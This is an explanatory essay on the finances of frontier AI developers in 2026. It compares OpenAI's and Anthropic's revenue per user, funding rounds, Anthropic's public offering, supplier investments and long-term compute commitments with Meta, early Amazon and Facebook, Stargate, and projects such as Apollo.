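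Personal agents are a newer product. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, so for now they are mainly a reason to subscribe. A developer could also earn commissions from sellers when its agents buy things. OpenAI tried charging commissions in 2025 with a checkout inside ChatGPT. At an illustrative 2% commission, a user would have to spend $1,000 through the agent to bring in as much as one month's subscription.

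Of the four, only advertising earns money directly from people who never pay. Sam Altman once called the idea of ads in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a "last resort", as Landymore recalls, but OpenAI introduced them in February 2026. Anthropic mocked the decision in Super Bowl commercials. By August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is fast for a six-month-old business but very small compared with Meta's advertising revenue, which was $63.06 billion in the third quarter alone (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). Anthropic has never sold an advertisement, and there is no sign in its S-1 that it plans to (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

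### Revenue per user

Dividing revenue by users shows how much a company makes from its audience. OpenAI doesn't publish its consumer revenue, but a ceiling is easy to find. Businesses now supply most of the company's sales, which came to about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Consumers therefore supplied at most about $5 billion, assuming that this was already true over the summer. ChatGPT went from roughly 1 billion weekly users to 1.2 billion during the quarter, so 1.1 billion is a fair average:

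$5 billion / 1.1 billion = about $4.50 per weekly user, or $1.50 a month.

Meta's revenue for the same quarter was $64.60 billion, and 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in September. That is $17.75 per daily user, up from the $14.48 that Barchart reports for a year earlier.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Users | Revenue per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, advertising only | About $0.25 billion | 1.1 billion weekly | $0.23 |
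| OpenAI, consumers | At most about $5 billion | 1.1 billion weekly | At most $4.50 |
| OpenAI, everything | About $10 billion | 1.1 billion weekly | $9 |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | 3.64 billion daily | $17.75 |
| Anthropic, everything | $16.96 billion | 245 million monthly (estimate for May) | $69 |

The comparison somewhat overstates Meta's lead because it uses Meta's daily users, and Meta must have more weekly users than daily ones. When Meta last published both daily and monthly totals, for the end of 2023, the daily figure was 80% of the monthly one. If that still holds, Meta has about 4.5 billion monthly users and earns about $14 from each. Its revenue per weekly user is therefore between $14 and $18, or three to four times the upper estimate for OpenAI.

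Meta can earn money from almost everyone who opens its apps by showing them advertisements, while OpenAI depends on the one user in twelve who pays. If 100 million people had each paid $20 a month all quarter, OpenAI would have collected $6 billion, which is above the ceiling. So either many of them joined partway through the quarter or many pay less than $20. Both are likely. OpenAI also sells a cheaper plan, Go, which cost $8 a month in the United States when it launched there in January 2026.

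Facebook earned far less per user in its early years. Its 2009 revenue was about $3 per monthly user for the whole year, or just under $5 in 2026 dollars. OpenAI's consumer business may earn nearly that much per user in a quarter. This is some reason to think that OpenAI could earn much more from its existing users, most obviously through advertising. But ChatGPT also costs more to run per user, so OpenAI needs more revenue from each user to break even.

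### A smaller public and a larger income

Anthropic's $69 per user would be nearly four times Meta's figure, but it does not measure what Anthropic earns from a typical person who uses Claude directly, because most of the money comes from companies that pay by the token, and the user count excludes most people who use those companies' products. Claude's audience has also grown since May, which would lower the figure.

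Anthropic's income depends little on a mass audience. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude had between a fifth and a quarter as many users as ChatGPT, yet Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 70% higher than OpenAI's. Anthropic also passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, though those data cover only Ramp's own clients.

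Meta AI has had more than a billion monthly users for over a year, but Meta's revenue from everything other than advertising, including headsets and smart glasses, was only about $1.5 billion in the third quarter. That figure includes any direct revenue from Meta AI, though the assistant may also help keep people in the apps where they see advertisements.

A large public following is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for earning a lot from AI models.

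## Money from outside investors

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion from investors in November 2026, before bankers' fees. That was more than three times the revenue it had recognised in the year to September. Sawyer's third test is whether a company competes for tens of billions of dollars from outside investors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI do. Google DeepMind doesn't, because its money comes from Alphabet.

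### Promises, payments and prices

Reports about fundraising often mix up four amounts:

- money pledged, which an investor has promised, often with conditions;
- money received, which has reached the company;
- valuation, the price investors put on the whole company;
- sales by existing holders, in which staff or early investors sell shares they already own and keep the proceeds.

A company can spend only the money it has received, which may be far less than investors have pledged, as with Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion by April 2026, when it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to Augment. Amazon's quarterly report of 31 July listed $15 billion of that promise as unused, as AllMind notes. Amazon had therefore pledged up to $33 billion and paid $18 billion, which matches the total in EconoTimes'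 *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Share sales by existing holders bring the company no money, though they can look like fundraising too. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

### How a funding round works

A private company and a lead investor first agree on what the company is worth without the new money, which is called the pre-money valuation. They divide it by the number of existing shares to get the price of a new one. Other investors join at that price, the company issues the shares, and the investors pay at once or in stages. Then

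post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money / post-money valuation.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Other investors brought the total to $122 billion in March, which made the post-money valuation $852 billion. The new investment bought 14.3% of the company and diluted existing stakes. Unless the terms protected it, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, but it was worth more than it had been the previous October.

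The difference between pre-money and post-money valuations matters when comparing companies. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 was post-money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its pre-money valuation, which excludes the $65 billion that investors had just put in, was $900 billion.

The table lists the main rounds since 2023. Figures from before 2026 come from company announcements and press reports.

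| Company and date | Amount, $ billions | Valuation, $ billions | Details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, January 2023 | About 10 | About 29 | Microsoft, paid over several years |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 40 | 300 | Mostly SoftBank, paid in stages |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 852 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 11 to 15 so far | 1,250 | Unfinished in early December |
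| Anthropic, May 2023 | 0.45 | About 4 | |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | 8 | None set | Amazon, through convertible notes |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 13 | 183 | |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | 380 | |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 | |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 117.6 | About 1,500 | Public offering and a private sale |

Anthropic's rounds before November add up to about $120 billion. PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private investment, gave a total of $126.8 billion before the offering, and Mowshowitz gave $141 billion after reading the S-1. Smaller rounds and other money from suppliers probably explain most of the difference. PitchBook's description of its total as capital "deployed" is misleading because Anthropic still had most of the money.

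### How a convertible note works

Convertible notes, like the ones behind most of Anthropic's net loss, let a company take money before anyone has agreed on a valuation. The investor's loan usually turns into shares when the company next sells some, often at a discount to what the new investors pay:

shares received = (loan + unpaid interest) / conversion price.

Suppose an investor lends $100 million that converts to shares at a 20% discount in the next funding round, and that round sells shares at $10. Ignoring interest, the loan converts at $8 a share, and the investor gets 12.5 million shares worth $125 million. If the company fails before that round, the investor is still a lender and has a claim ahead of the shareholders.

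Amazon's notes did much better. Some converted into preferred stock when Anthropic raised money in February 2026. Holders of preferred stock usually get their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter. In the second quarter it marked up its preferred stock by another $50.5 billion, according to AllMind. Together these gains come to nearly four times the $18 billion Amazon had paid. They are on paper until Amazon sells, but they count towards its reported profits.

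### Anthropic's public offering

A public offering lets anyone with a brokerage account become a shareholder. Anthropic's went through these steps:

1. Anthropic filed its S-1, first as a confidential draft.
2. It proposed a price range and a number of shares. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) gives these as $70 to $78 and 825 million, which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion.
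3. Executives presented the company to large investors while the banks running the sale, called underwriters, collected orders. Investors ordered several times the number of shares on offer, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026).
4. On 18 November, Anthropic set the price at $83 and increased the sale to about 980 million shares.
5. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next morning.

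Of the $81.3 billion raised, about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, and existing holders who sold some of their shares got the rest.

The underwriters also bought another 147 million shares at the same price, the full amount their option allowed. Anthropic (2026) gives the final total as $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. In a separate private sale, seven technology companies bought $26.0 billion of shares at $83. The public offering was the largest ever, with or without the option shares. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $86.25 billion including its option.

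At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion excluding shares that staff had yet to receive. Fortune (2026) put its valuation at $183 billion in December 2025.

On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News. They closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offering price. Investors who had bought in the offering gained $14.17 a share, or about $16 billion in total. In hindsight, Anthropic could have charged more. Companies often accept a first-day rise because an immediate fall annoys new shareholders and makes it harder to sell more shares later.

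### OpenAI's harder autumn

OpenAI has delayed any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times, and spent the autumn looking for private money instead. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its target after AI shares fell, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the round could reach $20 billion. CNBC gave a figure of $15 billion a few days later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

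*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the round was still open in early December. Investors complained about how little OpenAI disclosed about its finances and how fast it was spending. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that the "biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is based on an $11 billion sale of shares. It reflects what a few investors would pay for about 1% of the company, and the rest might not sell at the same price. The full $20 billion would cover OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for about five and a half months at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, so it may be an overstatement to say the company is in trouble, but it clearly can't go long without raising more.

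Anthropic and OpenAI are also competing for money from some of the same investors. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, co-led Anthropic's May round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). Sequoia also joined OpenAI's November round. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both companies.

### Suppliers who invest

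Much of the money comes from companies that sell the developers their chips and cloud computing. Amazon and Nvidia pledged $80 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, all of which stand to profit if Anthropic uses more compute. The shares they bought carry almost no votes.

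The table shows the main arrangements. The figures for Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in Anthropic are those the companies announced in November 2025, before the private sale.

| Supplier and developer | Investment | What the developer buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $18 billion paid, up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion of cloud services through April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | Up to $30 billion linked to revenue, and an option on $10 billion of shares | Cloud services and Google's AI chips |
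| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Use of Nvidia chips, through Microsoft's cloud |
| Broadcom in Anthropic | Up to $42 billion of notes | Leased AI chips |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion pledged | Cloud services |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion pledged | Chips |

Anthropic published the contracts behind several of these deals as exhibits to its S-1. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) goes through all 33 exhibits. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. Amazon's remaining money depends on amounts of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

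The exhibits also cap Amazon's stake at 12%. Fortune had cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens in June, so either those estimates were too high or the cap excludes some of Amazon's holdings. The cap keeps Amazon well short of control, which probably helps with antitrust regulators. It may also explain why Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest backers, did not buy shares in the November private sale.

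Broadcom's arrangement involves no cash at all. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees for leased chips, and Broadcom accepts notes in place of payment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay this interest as it goes along. Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter, so after five years a $1 billion note would stand at

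$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ = about $1.56 billion.

Outside lenders also finance chips. Augment describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a specially created company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The money never goes to Anthropic and doesn't appear in the table of funding rounds.

### Does this inflate demand?

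Critics call these arrangements circular. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $3 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, although the buyer paid with Nvidia's own money. In effect, Nvidia has traded $3 billion worth of chips, measured by what they cost to make, for shares priced at $10 billion. If Nvidia's shareholders take that revenue as a sign of independent demand, they will overestimate how many chips it can sell once it stops investing.

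Lucent, the equipment maker that took most of Bell Labs from AT&T, is an earlier example of the risk of lending to customers. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion in financing to its customers, many of them young telephone companies. When a number of them failed, Lucent lost both the sales and the loans.

Defenders reply that the chips do get used, and that developers pay for them mostly with money from their own customers. This is largely right for Anthropic, whose customers paid $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what it spent on compute. Even if Amazon pays everything it has pledged, its $33 billion would cover less than a third of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud. Google's revenue targets are a further safeguard, since Google can withhold money if customers don't appear. Amazon's terms are less reassuring because they release money as computing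 capacity grows rather than as customers pay.

The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were about twice its revenue, so investors covered roughly half of them. Two-thirds of the money in its largest funding round came from two suppliers. Some of OpenAI's spending on chips and cloud services therefore depends on its suppliers' willingness to keep investing.

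According to AsiaOne, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its computing providers need outside financing to buy chips, and that capacity could arrive late or cost more if they can't get it. Suppliers also invest in AI developers, so a fall in AI valuations would hurt a chipmaker's sales and its investments at the same time.

### Amazon and Facebook up to their offerings

Sawyer's comparison companies needed far less outside money. The table counts only money that reached each company, before fees. The older figures come from prospectuses and from press reports of early funding rounds.

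| | Amazon, 1997 | Facebook, 2012 | Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raised before the offering | About $9 million | $2.1 billion | $141 billion |
| Raised in the offering | $54 million | $6.8 billion | $117.6 billion, with the private sale |
| Total in 2026 dollars | $130 million | $13 billion | $259 billion |
| Valuation at the offering, in 2026 dollars | $0.9 billion | $150 billion | $1.5 trillion |
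| Total raised as a share of valuation | 14% | 9% | 17% |

Anthropic raised about twenty times as much as Facebook and two thousand times as much as Amazon. Amazon's $9 million came from relatives of its founder, Jeff Bezos, about twenty private investors and one venture capital firm, Kleiner Perkins. That figure stops at Amazon's public offering, so it leaves out the more than $2 billion the company borrowed between 1998 and 2000, mostly through convertible bonds. Even counting that debt, which is more than $4 billion in today's money, Anthropic raised far more.

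Relative to its valuation, though, Anthropic raised only a little more than Amazon did. Investors put in more money because they thought the company was worth more, and they didn't demand a much larger share of it for each dollar.

Facebook was already profitable and used its public offering largely to let early backers sell their shares, while Anthropic was raising money to spend. Existing holders supplied 57% of the $16 billion of shares sold in Facebook's offering and received $9.2 billion. Microsoft, which had paid $240 million for a small stake in 2007, was among the sellers. In Anthropic's offering, existing holders supplied about 2% of the shares.

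The table can't include OpenAI until the company lists its shares on a stock exchange. Its private rounds since 2019 total roughly $190 billion, including pledges that investors may not have paid yet.

### What investors want back

AT&T paid for Bell Labs because it wanted better telephone equipment. The governments behind CERN want physics research, and a grant agency usually wants published results. Unlike these funders, outside investors expect to sell their shares at a profit, so they need the company to become more valuable.

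The Next Web reports that the University of Michigan has already turned an early $20 million investment in OpenAI into $2 billion. That hundredfold return equals the limit OpenAI set for its first investors in 2019.

People who bought Anthropic at $1.5 trillion need a much larger business than the present one. If they want 10% a year and the company pays no dividends, it has to be worth

$1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ = about $3.9 trillion

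in ten years. Even the starting price implies a lot of growth. Investors in a large, established company might pay about 25 times its yearly profit, and at that ratio $1.5 trillion corresponds to $60 billion a year. Four times Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter is about $10 billion.

Outside investors sometimes fund AI start-ups before they have a product, as they did with OpenAI in 2019. But they can't fund research for its own sake, as a state can, or recover its cost through another business, as AT&T did. Google could waive DeepMind's £1.1 billion loan and still benefit from the research in its own products. An outside investor who writes off a stake in OpenAI gains nothing from another company's use of the research.

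## Capital expenditure and computing commitments

Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, or 3% of its revenue, according to Tully. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company had signed commitments worth $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. Most of that is for computing, and the total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

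Sawyer's fourth test is whether a company announces many billions in capital spending in partnership with governments. Anthropic fails a literal reading of this test. Other companies buy most of the buildings and chips that Anthropic uses, and Anthropic promises to pay them for years afterwards.

### Buying, renting and promising

A developer can get computing capacity in several ways, which differ mainly in how easily it can back out.

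| Arrangement | What the developer does | Can it back out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure | Buys buildings, chips or other equipment | No, though it can resell them |
| Lease | Rents a particular building or set of chips | Usually only if the owner defaults |
| Non-cancellable purchase contract | Promises to buy a minimum amount of computing | Only if the supplier breaks the contract |
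| Cancellable purchase contract | Buys computing until one side gives notice | Yes, after the notice period |
| Announced plan | Names a sum it hopes to spend | Yes, at any time |

Many non-cancellable contracts set a minimum bill. If the developer promises to spend at least *M* and uses computing worth *U*, then

payment = the larger of *U* and *M*.

A developer that promised $10 billion and used $7 billion would still pay $10 billion.

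These commitments are easy to miss in a company's accounts. Under US rules, a lease goes on the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, only when the lease starts. A contract for future cloud services generally stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026), the European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, and warned that such commitments can have the same economic effects as debt.

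Announced plans are much weaker commitments than binding contracts. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By early 2026 this had become a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

### What Anthropic has signed

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including the $70.7 billion, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Long property leases help explain the late dates. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a twenty-year lease on a Kentucky campus that will open in 2027 and 2028.

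The table shows the largest contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the three cloud minimums, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the exit terms. The chip lease figure comes from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), which describes an earlier, confidential draft of the S-1.

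| Supplier | Amount, $ billions | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least 121.3 | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | If Microsoft does the same; also for parts it never delivers |
| Broadcom-related chip leases | About 161.2 | Not stated | Only in a default |
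| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic must pay between about half and three-quarters of its $895.4 billion in commitments whatever happens, depending on how strictly one counts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on a tracker of published contracts, marks $441.7 billion as non-cancellable, nearly all of it from the three cloud minimums and the chip leases. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), Anthropic itself identified $213.8 billion of the total as terminable or conditional, which leaves about $682 billion. Much of the difference is probably leases that had not started by the end of September, which the tracker keeps separate.

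The conditions mostly concern the suppliers, some of which still have to obtain financing, a site or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic would then owe less but have fewer computers than it planned. All but $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027.

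Anthropic's total commitments have grown very quickly. Almazora describes a draft, reviewed by Reuters in September, that put them at $518 billion or more. Part of the increase since then comes from counting more leases, but AIStockWire calculates that Anthropic also signed or amended $245 billion of contracts after June. Rijo notes that the Google minimum alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the public filing and its first amendment.

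Anthropic excludes agreements with no fixed price from the $900.9 billion total. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under these agreements. Zinner describes one of them, for capacity that uses Google's own AI chips and arrives between 2028 and 2031.

### SpaceX's ninety days

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the main exception to this rigidity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice. By October the two companies had more than doubled the deal. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December.

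The $120.5 billion total is therefore the most Anthropic would pay. The capacity is covered by two agreements, which neither side can cancel during an initial period ending in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. If it did, it would pay between $12 billion and $19 billion from December onwards at the full monthly rate, depending on how the cost is divided between the two agreements.

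SpaceX can end the agreements just as easily, and Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. SpaceX told the SEC that if the agreements ended, it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Anthropic thus depends on a competitor that could take the computers back within months. Musk has also attacked Claude in public, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) takes its title from those attacks. SpaceX's prospectus, by contrast, describes Anthropic as "an AI research and development public benefit corporation" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

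SpaceX very likely supplied most of the expensive short-term compute that pushed Anthropic into an operating loss in the third quarter. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute that quarter, and SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the same period. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, so it may well use its exit from the SpaceX agreement.

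### Chips on credit

The Broadcom notes let Anthropic use chips before paying for them. Rijo reports that Anthropic can issue the notes only to cover its chip rent. If the leases come to $161.2 billion, the $42 billion of notes could cover about a quarter of it. The delay helps most in the early years, when the chips have only just started to bring in revenue. But unpaid interest will considerably increase the debt before Anthropic has to repay it.

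Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the debt owed by the separate company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent, the lenders could seek repayment from Broadcom.

Anthropic's own capital expenditure is likely to rise. According to Tully, it has begun to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic's capital expenditure could soon far exceed $482 million.

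### OpenAI's shifting total

In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later the company gave investors a target of $600 billion by 2030. It has since raised that target to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026), and to $856 billion in a July investor presentation, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The investment firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing infrastructure could reach $614 billion by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

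| Date | Figure | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Altman's total, over eight years |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Target for spending by 2030 |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Projected spending by 2030 |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Investor presentation |
| November 2026 | $614 billion | Bernstein's estimate of spending by 2030 under known contracts |
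| November 2026 | $730.4 billion | AIStockWire's count of signed contracts, over their full length |

Part of the fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion came from a change in the period covered, so it exaggerates how much OpenAI cut. The rise since February is more informative, because a company that raises its target by a quarter or more in five months has not settled on a spending plan. Bernstein's estimate is not directly comparable, because it assumes that every known contract runs on schedule and excludes anything OpenAI intends to buy but hasn't signed for.

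OpenAI's signed contracts total $730.4 billion, about eighteen years of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. Oracle accounts for $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion and Amazon for $138 billion. Outsiders can't judge how firm the commitments are because the public documents for those three contracts don't show whether OpenAI can cancel. An S-1, the filing a company makes before going public in the US, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

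### Stargate

Stargate best fits sawyer's fourth test. President Trump announced the project at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank on 21 January 2025, a month before the post appeared. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. At that point, most of the $500 billion was not backed by contracts.

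Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024. By September 2025 two of its eight planned buildings were running, and the partners had named five more sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest. They said these would bring the planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and the investment to more than $400 billion. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

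OpenAI buys computing from the Abilene data centre but doesn't own it. The developer Crusoe constructed the buildings with money from the investment firm Blue Owl and loans from JPMorgan. Oracle rents them for fifteen years, fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. Each company borrows or invests now and relies on payments from the next, so they all depend on OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle. In November 2026 Oracle said it had secured all the financing for its current round of building, including some from its suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

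American governments have mostly contributed through tax breaks and faster approvals. The plan as announced included no federal money, although Trump promised emergency declarations to help the partners build power supplies. Abilene waived 85% of the site's property taxes for ten years. Doña Ana County in New Mexico approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for its site, a legal device that exempts the developers from property tax. In return, the developers agreed to pay the county $360 million over thirty years. The county doesn't lend or guarantee the bond money.

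Foreign governments have come closer to investing directly. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, was one of Stargate's four original funders. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the government, is building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use. Stargate therefore meets the test's condition about governments, but private companies take most of the financial risk.

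### The companies that own the data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta report their capital expenditure, but Anthropic doesn't. The table uses the four companies' results for 2025 and the plans they gave investors in early 2026. Microsoft plans by fiscal year rather than calendar year, so the table estimates its 2026 figure as four times its spending in the last quarter of 2025. Microsoft's totals include some leases.

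| Company | 2025, $ billions | 2026 plan, $ billions | 2026 plan as a share of 2025 revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About 130 | About 200 | 28% |
| Alphabet | 91 | 175–185 | 45% |
| Microsoft | 118 | About 150 | 49% |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 62% |

The plans total about $650 billion for a single year, in which Anthropic's own capital spending was running at about $1 billion. Some of the $650 billion pays for computers that Anthropic and OpenAI will rent. Under the April deal, for instance, Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Adding Anthropic's commitments to Amazon's capital expenditure would therefore count some equipment twice.

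The owners can pay for much of this from their advertising, shopping and software profits, but they are also starting to need outside money. In October 2026, Meta sought up to $95 billion from a share offering to finance AI, according to Radar Digital.

Amazon built its first cloud business for far less. From 2006, when it launched Amazon Web Services, to 2010, its annual reports show total capital expenditure of $2.1 billion, or about $3.3 billion in 2026 dollars. Anthropic's bill for the next twelve months alone is more than twenty times what Amazon spent in those five years. The Amazon figure excludes leased servers but includes warehouses, so the cloud's share was smaller. Amazon's capital expenditure never exceeded 3% of annual revenue in that period, and its operations brought in about five times as much cash as it spent this way, so it could have written off the entire cloud business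 and continued selling books.

### The bomb, the Moon and the collider

Laboratories have also taken part in enormous building projects. The table compares three that governments paid for, with conversions based on consumer prices.

| Project | Main years of spending | Cost at the time | In 2026 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | 1942–1945 | $1.9 billion | About $36 billion |
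| Apollo, which put people on the Moon | 1960–1973 | $25.8 billion | About $260 billion |
| Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator | 1998–2008 | About 4.6 billion Swiss francs, for the machine alone | About $6 billion |

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is three times the combined cost of the three projects, but this comparison somewhat overstates the difference because Anthropic will pay much of the money in the 2030s and 2040s, when a dollar will buy less. If prices rise by 3% a year and Anthropic spreads its later payments evenly, the commitments are worth roughly $740 billion in 2026 dollars, still well over twice the projects' total. The $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months is more than NASA's budget in its peak year, 1966, which was about $60 billion in today's money.

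The collider is better evidence about laboratories than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, because it is itself a scientific instrument and its operators have nothing to sell. The laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, according to *Atomic Audit* (1998), a history of American nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz. Most of the rest went on factories in Tennessee and Washington state that produced uranium and plutonium. Apollo likewise spent most of its money on contractors who built rockets and spacecraft. Anthropic's computers fall somewhere between the collider and these projects, since they both run experiments and serve customers.

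The source of their money is a stronger reason to treat frontier AI developers differently from laboratories than the amount they spend on equipment, since a laboratory can also spend very large sums. Congress paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings out of taxes and public borrowing, and neither project had to earn anything back. CERN borrowed for its collider, including €300 million from the European Investment Bank in 2002, but it could repay the loan from its member states' annual contributions. Anthropic has to find customers. It warns in its S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

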